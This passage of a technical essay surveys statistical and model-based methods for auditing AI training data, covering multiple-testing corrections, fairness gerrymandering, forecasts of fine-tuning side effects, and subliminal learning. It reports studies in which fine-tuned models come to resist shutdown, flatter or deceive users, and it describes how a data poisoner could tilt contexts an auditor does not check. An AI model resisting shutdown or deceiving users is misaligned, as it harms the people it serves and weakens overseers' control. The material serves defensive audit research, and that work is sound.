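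A Bonferroni correction for 230 tests would falsely flag about two of these clean slices on average, instead of the intended 0.05. The auditor has to correct for all 10,000 slices that the search examined. These are easy to count when an algorithm works through a fixed set of combinations, but much harder to count when a person browses the data, notices something odd and then decides what to test. Confirming the chosen slices on fresh rows avoids the problem, because only those slices then count as tests.

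No correction can help if the auditor is free to define a slice by its scores. The lowest-scoring 1% of a clean dataset, for example, will average about 2.7 SD below the rest. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about fairness, since anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. A slice therefore has to follow a rule that doesn't depend on the score, such as "German conversations about invoices", and the set of allowed rules has to be limited.

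### Templates, skewed scores and harmless differences

All these thresholds assume that the auditor knows how much an average varies by chance. Generators that reuse templates undermine this assumption. If each template produces k rows, and the scores of two rows from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of rows = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With 20 rows per template and a correlation of only 0.05, 861 rows carry as much information as about 440 independent ones. The true standard error is therefore 1.4 times what the auditor calculates.

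In a single test at the 5% level, this error raises the false-alarm rate to about 16%. In a search through 100,000 clean slices with a Bonferroni correction, the auditor would expect 0.05 false alarms but get about 32. The proportional increase is much larger in the search because its stricter threshold lies far out in the tail, where a small error in the scale changes the probability by a large factor. With a correlation of 0.5, the same search would produce about 12,000 false alarms. An auditor who knows which template produced each row can average the scores within each template and treat each average as one observation.

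Skewed scores can cause a similar error. If most replies score 9 or 10 for deference and a few score 2, the average of 100 scores may not follow the normal curve closely enough for a calculated probability of 1 in 2 million to be accurate. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) describes methods that correct p-values by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the observed data to see how much the average varies.

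Large slices have the opposite problem, because they can reveal differences too small to matter. Suppose the replies in the audited data are slightly longer than those in the reference data, and the grading model scores them 0.1 points (0.05 SD) lower because of their length. A test on the 10,000 conversations about invoices would flag this difference about half the time, even at the threshold for 100,000 tests.

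A minimum shift removes such flags as long as harmless differences stay below it. Auditors can also measure how much slices usually differ from the reference data. The statistician Bradley Efron recommended this approach for gene studies, in which thousands of clean tests often vary more than theory predicts. Donoho and Jin applied it to data from leukaemia and lung cancer patients by subtracting the average of all the test scores from each score and dividing the result by the scores' standard deviation.

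Suppose an auditor divides the office dataset into 250 slices of 400 conversations and expresses each slice's shift in standard errors. In theory, clean slices average 0 with an SD of 1. If they instead average −1 with an SD of 1.5, a slice at −5.5 is only 3 of these SDs from the average. It therefore falls short of the 3.72 threshold for 250 tests, which it would have easily passed without the adjustment. Measuring slices against their observed average would also subtract any tilt they all share, but that tilt would be visible in the dataset average.

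### The work behind each flag

Someone has to follow up every flag. If reading and regrading a slice takes half an hour, 5,000 uncorrected false alarms would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Testing each flagged slice inside the full mixture with three training runs would require about 15,000 runs.

Correction removes most of this work, but a real tilt can still produce many flags. Suppose the 500 German conversations about invoices have a shift of 0.5 SD, and five irrelevant features, such as whether the message mentions a deadline, are each present in half of them, independently of one another. Requiring one of these features leaves about 250 rows, and requiring two leaves about 125. Both are enough to pass the threshold more often than not, so one tilt could produce up to 16 flags. Slice Finder avoids this repetition by not subdividing a slice that has already qualified,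 but Chung and colleagues warn that even a handful of problematic slices can overwhelm a user who has to analyse each one.

Running more tests therefore requires few extra rows, but it makes mistakes in every other part of the audit more harmful. An undetected correlation between rows that does little harm in a list of ten contexts can produce dozens of false alarms in an open search, and the auditor then has to work out which flags are worth a training run.

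### Testing whether any slice is tilted

When many slices have a tilt but each tilt is too weak to pass a corrected threshold, the auditor can check whether the tests as a whole produce more low p-values than a clean dataset would. The statistician John Tukey called this idea higher criticism. In his example, a scientist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

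Tukey's score compares the share of significant tests with the share expected by chance:

HC(α) = √N × (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Here N is the number of tests. The young scientist's score at the 5% level is −0.43. Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect, and the scientist would have needed 20 significant tests to reach it.

Testing at a single level such as 5% may miss the evidence, so *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) uses the highest score over a range of levels. Trying many levels is a form of multiple testing, so the highest score needs a threshold above 2. P-values below 1/N can make the score erratic. For a version that ignores them, Donoho and Jin give thresholds of 3.17 for 1,000 tests and 3.30 for 125,000 tests, at the 5% level.

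Suppose an auditor divides the office dataset into 1,000 slices of 100 conversations. In 25 slices the assistant is 0.2 SD too reluctant, and in another 25 it is 0.2 SD too submissive. The tilts cancel in the dataset average, and a Bonferroni correction would flag only about one of the 50 tilted slices on average. But typically about 73 slices would be significant at the 5% level, compared with the 50 expected by chance, which gives a score of 3.4. At the 1% level, about 24 would be significant, compared with 10 expected by chance, which gives a score of 4.3. Both scores are above the threshold of 3.17.

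The advantage can be larger when there are more tests. Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests, of which a thousand had a true shift of 2 standard errors. Bonferroni would detect at least one of these shifts only about a third of the time, but in 100 repetitions the higher criticism scores were clearly separate from those of clean data. Donoho and Jin describe the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure as a method for rare but strong effects, and higher criticism as one for rare and weak effects.

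However, higher criticism doesn't identify which slices have a tilt. In the example, 10 of the 24 slices significant at the 1% level would be clean. An auditor might ask the developer for a larger sample from the generator, or group similar slices and test the groups.

Higher criticism is also very sensitive to harmless differences, because it is designed to detect slight differences across many slices. Efron's adjustment reduces this problem but can also remove real tilt. The 50 tilted slices widen the spread of the thousand test scores, and dividing by that wider spread would reduce the higher criticism score at the 1% level from 4.3 to about 1.5.

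Overlapping slices are a problem here too, because strong correlation between tests can make the standard thresholds unsuitable. Donoho and Jin also show how much a p-value can depend on the way it is calculated. For the leukaemia data, simulating normally distributed scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. Shuffling the real data many times and recalculating the score gave about 0.01, which is still evidence of a real effect but much weaker. An auditor could similarly shuffle conversations between the audited and reference groups within each context, keeping rows from the same template together. Recalculating the score after each of many shuffles would show how high it gets when there is no tilt.

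### Fairness gerrymandering

An audit that checks each context on a short list separately can miss a tilt that appears only in combinations of those contexts. Kearns and colleagues call the equivalent problem in classifiers "fairness gerrymandering". For example, in a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a classifier might accept all the Black men and white women and no one else. It would accept half of each race and half of each gender, so a check by race or by gender alone would find nothing wrong, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

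A related problem arose in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, a case described by Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*. Five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court did not let them sue on behalf of Black women, rather than Black people or women in general. The judge was concerned that protected classes would proliferate.

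In the office dataset, the assistant could be too reluctant in German conversations about invoices and English conversations about travel, and equally too submissive in German conversations about travel and English conversations about invoices. If the four groups are the same size, testing each language and each topic separately finds no shift, because the opposite shifts cancel out.

The obvious solution is to check every combination. Kearns and colleagues define a group's unfairness as its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. This is the dilution formula again, so a small group counts as very unfair only if its acceptance rate is far from the overall rate. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d groups. The number of rows needed to estimate all their rates to within ε is proportional to d/ε², so the data needed grows only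 with the logarithm of the number of groups, as in the table of thresholds.

Computation is the harder part. Twenty attributes give about a million groups, which a computer can check one by one. Sixty give about 10^18, so an auditor needs an algorithm that finds the worst group without checking them all.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. A learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a class of simple rules. The problem is "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than guessing. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must, with high probability and in reasonable time, find a rule with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ is no larger than ε.

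The link is easiest to see when the overall acceptance rate is 50%. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the population and has an acceptance rate of 50% + b. Its unfairness is s × b. Now use membership of the group to predict the classifier's decisions, guessing "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. The guess is right for 50% + b of the members. The acceptance rate outside the group must be below 50% to balance this, so the guess also does better than chance there. Together,

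accuracy = 1/2 + 2 × s × b.

An unfair group is therefore equivalent to a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance. If a rule's accuracy is below 50%, swapping its two guesses raises it above 50%.

For a dataset audit, this turns the search for a tilted slice into ordinary classifier training. The auditor labels each reply by whether it falls in the more or less reluctant half of the dataset, then trains a classifier to predict the label from the user's message alone. If German conversations about invoices made up 10% of the data and 80% of their replies were in the reluctant half, the unfairness would be 0.03 and the best simple rule would be right 56% of the time. If the classifier succeeds, the messages it labels "reluctant" form a candidate slice. As with Slice Finder, the auditor should base the labels on how each reply differs from a trusted model's reply.

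The equivalence also means that auditing is as hard as agnostic learning, which is known to be difficult. Kearns and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem on every dataset in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even for groups defined by simple combinations such as "German and invoices and urgent". It also holds for half-spaces, which are groups whose members have a weighted sum of attributes above some cutoff. A linear classifier on text embeddings defines such groups.

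Well-behaved data make the problem only partly easier. For normally distributed attributes, Hsu and colleagues found an efficient way to search half-spaces that contain exactly half the population, to any fixed accuracy. For half-spaces of other sizes, they showed under a cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful result, or even reliably determine whether an unfair group exists.

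*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the negative result to half-spaces that split the population equally. The result applies when the margin of error must shrink as the number of attributes grows, so it is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which works for a fixed margin. Slight unfairness is therefore the difficult case, and a mild tilt in a small slice, such as the one in the shutdown conversations, is slight in this sense.

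These results describe the worst case, and real datasets may be much easier. Machine learning regularly succeeds at problems that are hard in theory. The equivalence holds for each distribution of data separately, so if an ordinary learning method can predict reluctance in a particular dataset, it can also find a tilted slice there.

Kearns and colleagues tested this on data about crime in 1,994 US communities. One algorithm learned to predict which communities had high crime rates, and a second used linear regression to look for unfairly treated groups among all half-spaces of 18 attributes, mostly related to race. Whenever the second found such a group, the first had to adjust. The resulting models ranged from one with an error rate of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with an error rate of about 21% and no unfairness that the search could detect. Always predicting low crime would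 have given an error rate of about 30%.

The 21% model may still treat some group unfairly. Hsu and colleagues point out that regression is not guaranteed to find the worst group, even in principle. Rounding errors and shortcuts in the search can also make optimisation software that aims for an exact answer report that no unfairly treated group exists when one does.

If an auditor's classifier finds no tilted slice, the dataset may be clean, or it may be tilted in a slice that the classifier cannot learn to recognise.

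## How well auditors predict side effects with and without a list

In autumn 2026, two research teams tested whether auditors can read a dataset and predict what training on it will do to a model. Nearly all the auditors were AI models. The tests either listed the resulting behaviours, such as flattery or resistance to shutdown, or left them open. No auditor received a list of contexts to check in the data, so the tests are only indirect evidence on whether to use a list of contexts or an open search.

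### Forecasting 16 named failure modes

*Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026) poses over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular kind of misbehaviour, or failure mode, clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, flattery and resistance to shutdown. The researchers found the answers by fine-tuning the models.

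Ten of the datasets each contain one failure mode in one field, such as overconfident forecasts in finance. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public training sets, and in ten of these, bad examples make up 10% to 50% of the data.

To measure a failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each, and put every question to the model 20 times before and after fine-tuning. In one question, a user asks whether it isn't a smart move to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer applauds the idea. An effect had to meet two conditions. The misaligned answers had to become more frequent consistently enough across the 200 questions to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The average increase also had to exceed what harmless fine-tuning does to the same model:

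minimum increase = average drift + K × SD of the drift.

Drift here is the change after fine-tuning on each of the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless runs would pass. Without this second condition, an increase of half a percentage point could count as an effect. The questions are the same for every dataset, so they could miss a model that misbehaves only in the context it was trained on (conditional misalignment).

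The researchers scored forecasters on 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets held back for the test. Fine-tuning had an effect in 95 of these cases, or 22%. The main measure was the AUROC (the same as the AUC in the X-ray studies), which is the probability that a forecaster ranks a random case with an effect above a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

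Leading models predicted side effects poorly when asked directly. Given 100 training examples, a definition of the failure mode and some sample questions, they scored AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. Showing two of them up to 350 examples did not help. Models that predicted the effect on themselves scored 0.448. Direct predictions improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the models were also told what the same data had done to weaker models, but an auditor would have to train those weaker models first.

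### Why the broad signal mattered

A forecaster that combined four signals reached an AUROC of 0.801 without training any model on the new dataset:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs | 0.96 |
| Specific push | How coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Broad push | The dataset's strongest push towards any of the 16 failure modes | 2.40 |
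| Starting rate | How often the model chose misaligned answers before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

The two measures of push come from reading the data. GPT-5, which has no list of behaviours at this stage, first explores the dataset, typically sampling 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows, and writes a short report on anything that might corrupt a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows, and scores from 0 to 100 the push towards each failure mode on the list.

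A logistic regression turns the four signals into a probability of an effect. It measures each signal in standard deviations from its average, multiplies that value by the signal's weight, and adds the results to a constant of −1.97 to get the log-odds. When all four signals are average, the predicted probability is 12%. Raising both measures of push by one standard deviation increases it to 48%.

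The broad push has the largest weight because a dataset that caused one failure mode usually caused several. Its correlation with the number of failure modes was 0.79. A dataset of flattering business advice may therefore make a model more deceptive even if nothing in it resembles deception, and the specific score for deception could understate that risk.

However, the weights exaggerate the difference between the two measures of push. The measures have a correlation of 0.97, and this overlap causes the negative weight on the specific push. Dropping either measure doesn't make the forecaster worse, but dropping both does. The next table shows versions fitted on slightly less data, which is why the full forecaster scores 0.797. The last two columns give the average AUROC among cases that share a failure mode and among cases that share a dataset.

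| Signals used | All cases | Same failure mode | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

The base rate alone beats every direct prediction by a leading model, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous dataset from a harmless one, since it is the same for both. Reading the data helps to distinguish them, but not to predict which failure modes a given dataset will cause. The AUROC for that task stays at 0.841. The forecaster mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is in general.

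This suggests that an auditor could usefully flag a dataset without naming the right behaviour. The evidence is incomplete, because the broad push is still a maximum over 16 named failure modes. *Alignment Forecasting* proposes leaving some failure modes out of the list and checking whether the forecaster still flags datasets that cause them, but the researchers have not run that test.

The result also does not show that such a reader would notice a tilt in a small slice of the data. In the ten datasets built around a failure mode, a model had checked that every answer contained an identifiable instance of the failure, whereas a tilt may not be visible in any single answer. When the researchers mixed bad examples into real data, the bad examples made up at least 10% of the total. If a slice makes up 1% of a 1,000-row dataset, it has ten rows, and a random sample of 150 rows would include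 none of them about a fifth of the time.

### Filtering with the forecasts

The researchers also used the forecasts to clean data. They took 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public set of conversations that had passed a content filter, and had a model remove rows that showed a predicted failure mode. It removed 244. They then fine-tuned models on the remaining 756 and on the full 1,000.

On the multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced the misalignment that fine-tuning added, but usually by very little. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers by 2.05 percentage points without filtering and 0.92 with it. For GPT-4.1, the increase was 1.28 points without filtering, 1.17 after removing 244 rows chosen by forecast, and 0.73 after removing 244 random rows. Choosing rows by forecast therefore had no demonstrated advantage over random removal for GPT-4.1.

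Longer conversations gave no clear evidence of a benefit from filtering either. Using Petri, the researchers ran 1,500 simulated conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The last two are too close to tell apart. UltraChat may contain little to remove. When flattering business advice made up 10% of the data, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

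Finding the responsible rows is a separate problem from judging the whole dataset. In a mixture where a quarter of the rows were deliberately weak coding help, a classifier found 2% of those rows on its own and 21% when it also had the forecast. Even if an auditor finds the right rows, deleting them may not remove the behaviour. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts did not remove a model's confusion about dates or its tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario, but having a different generator write the answers did.

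### Choosing from eight behaviours or guessing freely

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, published in November 2026, tested auditors on data with less obvious problems. It presents 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. They look more or less like ordinary training data, but each causes one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, suggesting drink-driving or talking like someone from the 19th century. In one dataset, people ask everyday questions and get ordinary answers, but a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Because the researchers searched for datasets whose effects are hard to predict, auditors would probably miss fewer effects in typical data.

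In the test with a list, three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours. All three missed the target behaviour in 20% of datasets. In the open test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the dataset and named up to four effects it expected, and a judge rated how well each guess matched the target. In 19% of datasets, none of the guesses matched at all.

The two figures are almost equal, but the tests differed in too many ways for this to mean that the formats work equally well:

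| | With a list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Three versions of GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Guesses per dataset | One per auditor, three in all | Up to four |
| What counted as a hit | At least one auditor chose the target | At least one guess resembled the target, even weakly |
| Datasets missed | 20% | 19% |

Auditors are much more likely to be right by chance when they have a list. If three auditors chose from it independently and at random, all three would miss the target in (7/8)³, or 67%, of datasets, so at least one would pick it in the other third. An auditor who has to describe the behaviour without a list has no such help, but the open test made up for this with lenient scoring. The best guess was a full match in 19% of datasets, a partial match in 37% and a weak or ambiguous one in 25%. The open auditor would have missed 44% of the effects if only partial and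 full matches counted, and 81% if only full matches did. The judge also saw misbehaving answers from the fine-tuned model, so it could credit a guess that described the behaviour in different words.

The list also contained the right answer every time, which real auditors can't count on.

Neither test measured false alarms, because every dataset had an effect. In the test with a list, auditors learned this from the instructions and could not answer "none of these". The researchers had removed that option because auditors chose it too often in an early experiment, which suggests that the same auditors would miss the effects in many of these datasets in a real audit. A fair comparison would give one auditor both formats, with the same number of guesses and the same standard for a match. It would also include datasets with no effect and effects missing from the list.

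### Researchers against models

The team recruited 25 machine learning researchers, most at PhD level, to check whether people also find the effects surprising. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, choosing from the same eight behaviours. They saw ten examples at first, could open all 150, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

In 63% of cases, they named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Random guessing would have scored 50%, not one in eight, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol with extra reasoning scored 86%, and the three auditors from the test with a list scored between 81% and 88% on the same datasets.

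| Which answers counted | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol with extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Sol's lead over the researchers is large under either rule, but its 86% depends heavily on one answer. When Sol did not name the target, it usually chose resistance to shutdown, which 43 of the 64 datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading the data, would have scored at least 67% and beaten the researchers. The 57% is therefore better evidence that Sol can infer these effects from the data.

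Fine-tuning in general may explain why resistance to shutdown is so common. Before fine-tuning, the small model often answered questions about its own shutdown with disclaimers or standard refusals. The researchers believe that fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with the question, whatever the data were about. They later found that even ordinary training data raised some behaviours above the threshold they had used. In a follow-up collection with 18 behaviours, an effect had to be clearly larger than the change after fine-tuning on random ordinary data to count, a requirement much like the second condition in *Alignment Forecasting*.

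Multiple effects remained common under the stricter rule. The team fine-tuned the small model again on 540 datasets from the new collection. Of the datasets that reproduced their target behaviour, 96% also caused at least one other behaviour, with an average of four others. All three auditors with a list missed the target in 44% of the 540 datasets, but this fell to 28% when a guess could match any behaviour the dataset caused. Under the same change, the share of datasets in which none of the open guesses matched fell from 9% to 2%.

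Much of the apparently strong 2% result for open guessing could be luck. In 7% of cases, a guess matched a behaviour that the dataset did not cause. Four guesses and five behaviours give 20 possible matches. If each had an independent 7% chance of occurring, there would be at least one match about 77% of the time.

Some of the effects are also unstable, which limits how well any auditor can predict them. Only 66% of the 540 datasets met the strict rule for their own target when the team repeated the fine-tuning, and most failures involved weak effects. In the original collection, 53% of the datasets that fooled all three auditors caused the target behaviour in all five other models tested, compared with 84% of those that all three auditors read correctly.

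Both teams fine-tuned models on each dataset separately. A forecast that is correct for one dataset alone may be wrong for the full mixture because of homeopathic learning, which Clarke and colleagues described.

### Predicting from internal representations

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for effects that a reader cannot see. *From Data to Behavior*, from February 2026, simulates training by adding a summary of the data to the model's internal state. The untrained model reads each training example, and the method records its hidden state, a list of numbers, at the last token. It averages these lists over the dataset to get h. While the model answers test questions, the method changes its hidden state a to

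a + α × h,

where α sets the strength. If the model now mentions pandas more often when someone asks for its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. The calculation is done separately for each layer of the network.

The researchers tried this on datasets from models with instructions to love a particular animal, politician or place. They had removed every example with a visible trace of the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each favourite:

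| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on neutral data also reduced mentions of New York, to 0.8%, so most of that drop came from fine-tuning itself, an effect the method failed to predict, rather than from the preference in the data.

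GPT-4o found nothing in the same data, even though its instructions named the preference to look for and explained that it might be hidden in patterns of wording. Naming the preference did not help because the examples no longer showed it. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since language models had already helped to screen the data and what remained was by design hard for a language model to detect.

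The method used about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning. For the panda data on Qwen3-14B, it took 449 seconds instead of 2,519. The size of the effect it predicts depends on α. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the strongest effect that appeared before the model's answers became incoherent. An auditor could use the same rule, but it gives no reason to expect the predicted effect to match the real one in size.

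This method also needs a list of behaviours, because someone has to write test questions about pandas before it can predict anything about them. A related result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also depends on test questions written in advance. A model's internal activations on those questions before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

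Other methods that use a model's internals need no such list. Bhalla and colleagues predicted flattery in answers about physics by comparing features of preferred and rejected replies, without first naming the behaviour or the context. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that an unsupervised method had identified a hidden trait in a poisoned dataset. Their experiments also used a clean counterpart of the dataset.

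*From Data to Behavior* averages over the whole dataset, which is its main weakness when a tilt appears in only one context. In its preference tests, every training example came from a model with the preference, and the researchers left mixtures of biased and normal data for later work. In the invented office dataset, the 1,000 shutdown conversations would contribute only 1% of h, which would dilute their tilt just as an average score does.

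## Poisoners who avoid the list, and tilt that no slice shows

A poisoner can exploit anything predictable about an audit. Suppose a dataset has 100 contexts, the poisoner tilts one, and the auditor can check only ten. If the auditor always checks the same ten and the poisoner knows which they are, the poisoner can tilt one of the other 90 and always avoid detection. If the auditor instead picks ten at random and keeps the selection secret, the chance of catching the poisoner is 10%.

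No other way of choosing ten contexts does better against a poisoner who knows the method. The probabilities of checking each context add up to ten, so they average 10% across the 100 contexts, and the poisoner can always pick a context whose probability is no higher than that.

The 10% chance of detection assumes that a check never misses a tilt. If checks have 80% power, the chance drops to 8%, and a poisoner can lower it further by accepting a milder tilt. The chance rises if the poisoner tilts more contexts. With five tilted contexts, a random draw includes at least one of them 42% of the time. It also rises if the poisoner attacks repeatedly. The table assumes perfect checks and a poisoner who tilts one context per dataset and avoids any context that the auditor always checks.

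| How the auditor chooses ten contexts | Chance of detection in one dataset | Chance over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten every time | 0% | 0% |
| Five permanent, five drawn from the other 95 | 5.3% | 48% |
| All ten drawn at random | 10% | 72% |

The auditor should make a new draw for each dataset after the supplier has delivered it, so that there is nothing to leak beforehand. The auditor can still commit to the tests in advance by writing down all 100 definitions and the decision rules, leaving only the choice of contexts to chance, and correcting the significance level for ten tests.

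Permanent checks also keep successive datasets comparable, and nobody places an accidental tilt to avoid the list. They make sense, too, when some contexts are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a tilt in any of five severe contexts, such as shutdown requests, would do 10 units of harm, and a tilt anywhere else would do 1. Against ten random checks, the poisoner would choose a severe context and do 9 units of harm on average. If the auditor always checks the five severe contexts and draws the other five at random, the expected harm falls to 0.95. The optimal strategy, checking each severe context 91% of the time and each of the others about 6%, lowers it only to 0.94.

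In this example, nearly all the protection comes from the permanent checks. Ten permanent checks that included the severe contexts would limit the harm to 1 on their own. But the calculation assumes that a tilt does harm only in its own context and that the poisoner chooses among the 100 contexts the auditor has written down.

### Does a poisoner have to touch the target context?

A defender of fixed lists might reply that a poisoner with a specific aim has little choice about which conversations to tilt. To make a model resist shutdown, for example, the poisoner would have to tilt the shutdown conversations, which the auditor always checks.

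Experiments on narrow training data contradict this. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 obsolete American names from an 1838 book. The model adopted a broad 19th-century persona, although its training data were only about birds. Clarke and colleagues note that the original experiments found a much weaker effect in open-weight models. Betley and colleagues' other datasets had effects such as a pro-Israel slant, and *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* later found ordinary-looking data that made a model resist shutdown.

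Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far bad behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking, DIY and cybersecurity. They converted each rate into a position on the normal curve, written Φ⁻¹, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models then lay close to a single straight line:

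Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject).

For example, if α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 34% of DIY questions. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so it reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned about the trained subject. Once the model had learned the behaviour well, training only the last three layers of the network reduced the spread even when the rate of unsafe advice on the trained subject was the same.

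Models that learned to flatter people who asked for legal advice also flattered people about as often when they asked about finance, security or sport. Finding no flattery in the finance slice of the training data would therefore be poor evidence that a model will not flatter investors.

The reply is still partly right, because behaviour spreads more easily to similar contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. Across twelve settings, the correlation between this distance and misbehaviour after training averaged about −0.72. An auditor can measure the distance before training, and could weight the random draw towards contexts close to shutdown requests.

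Good data can also limit how far bad behaviour spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned on bad advice alone. The experiments on conditional misalignment also included good conversations about other subjects, which kept most ordinary answers clean. Clean shutdown conversations may protect a model's shutdown behaviour to some extent. Whether that is enough depends on the rest of the dataset, so the auditor has to test how the trained model responds to shutdown requests even if the shutdown slice passes its audit.

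### Subliminal learning

In the bird experiment, an auditor could at least see that the names were out of date. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait. An auditor may therefore find no sign of the trait in any slice.

In the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, a teacher model told to love owls continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

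Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified case shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the original ones by a small amount δ, and let the matrix J describe how the output for a given input changes with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and δ is

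δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative, whether the input is a list of numbers or an invoice. However, the theorem does not give the size of the effect, or determine which of the teacher's traits will become noticeable in the student.

Suppose an auditor finds the tilt in the shutdown slice of the office dataset, and the company deletes those 1,000 conversations. The same generator wrote the other 99,000, and they could still pass on its reluctance to a student that started from the same weights as the generator. Slicing by meaning may not help, because the replies about invoices and travel may look just like clean ones. A fixed list and an open search would then both fail, since neither would find a slice with an unusual score.

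A better reader might spot the signal if it consisted of faint associations. For instance, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this explanation by adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. If the transfer relied on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They concluded that accidental quirks of the weights, which teacher and student share, play a key role, though perhaps not the only one.

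The transfer is partly predictable, however. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one trait can also strengthen similar traits in the student, and that testing only for the teacher's trait can miss this. An auditor who knows that a generator resists shutdown should therefore also test the student for related dispositions, such as resistance to correction.

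### Faithful paraphrases

Few companies train assistants on lists of random numbers, but the effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated things such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that contained no words connected with the animal.

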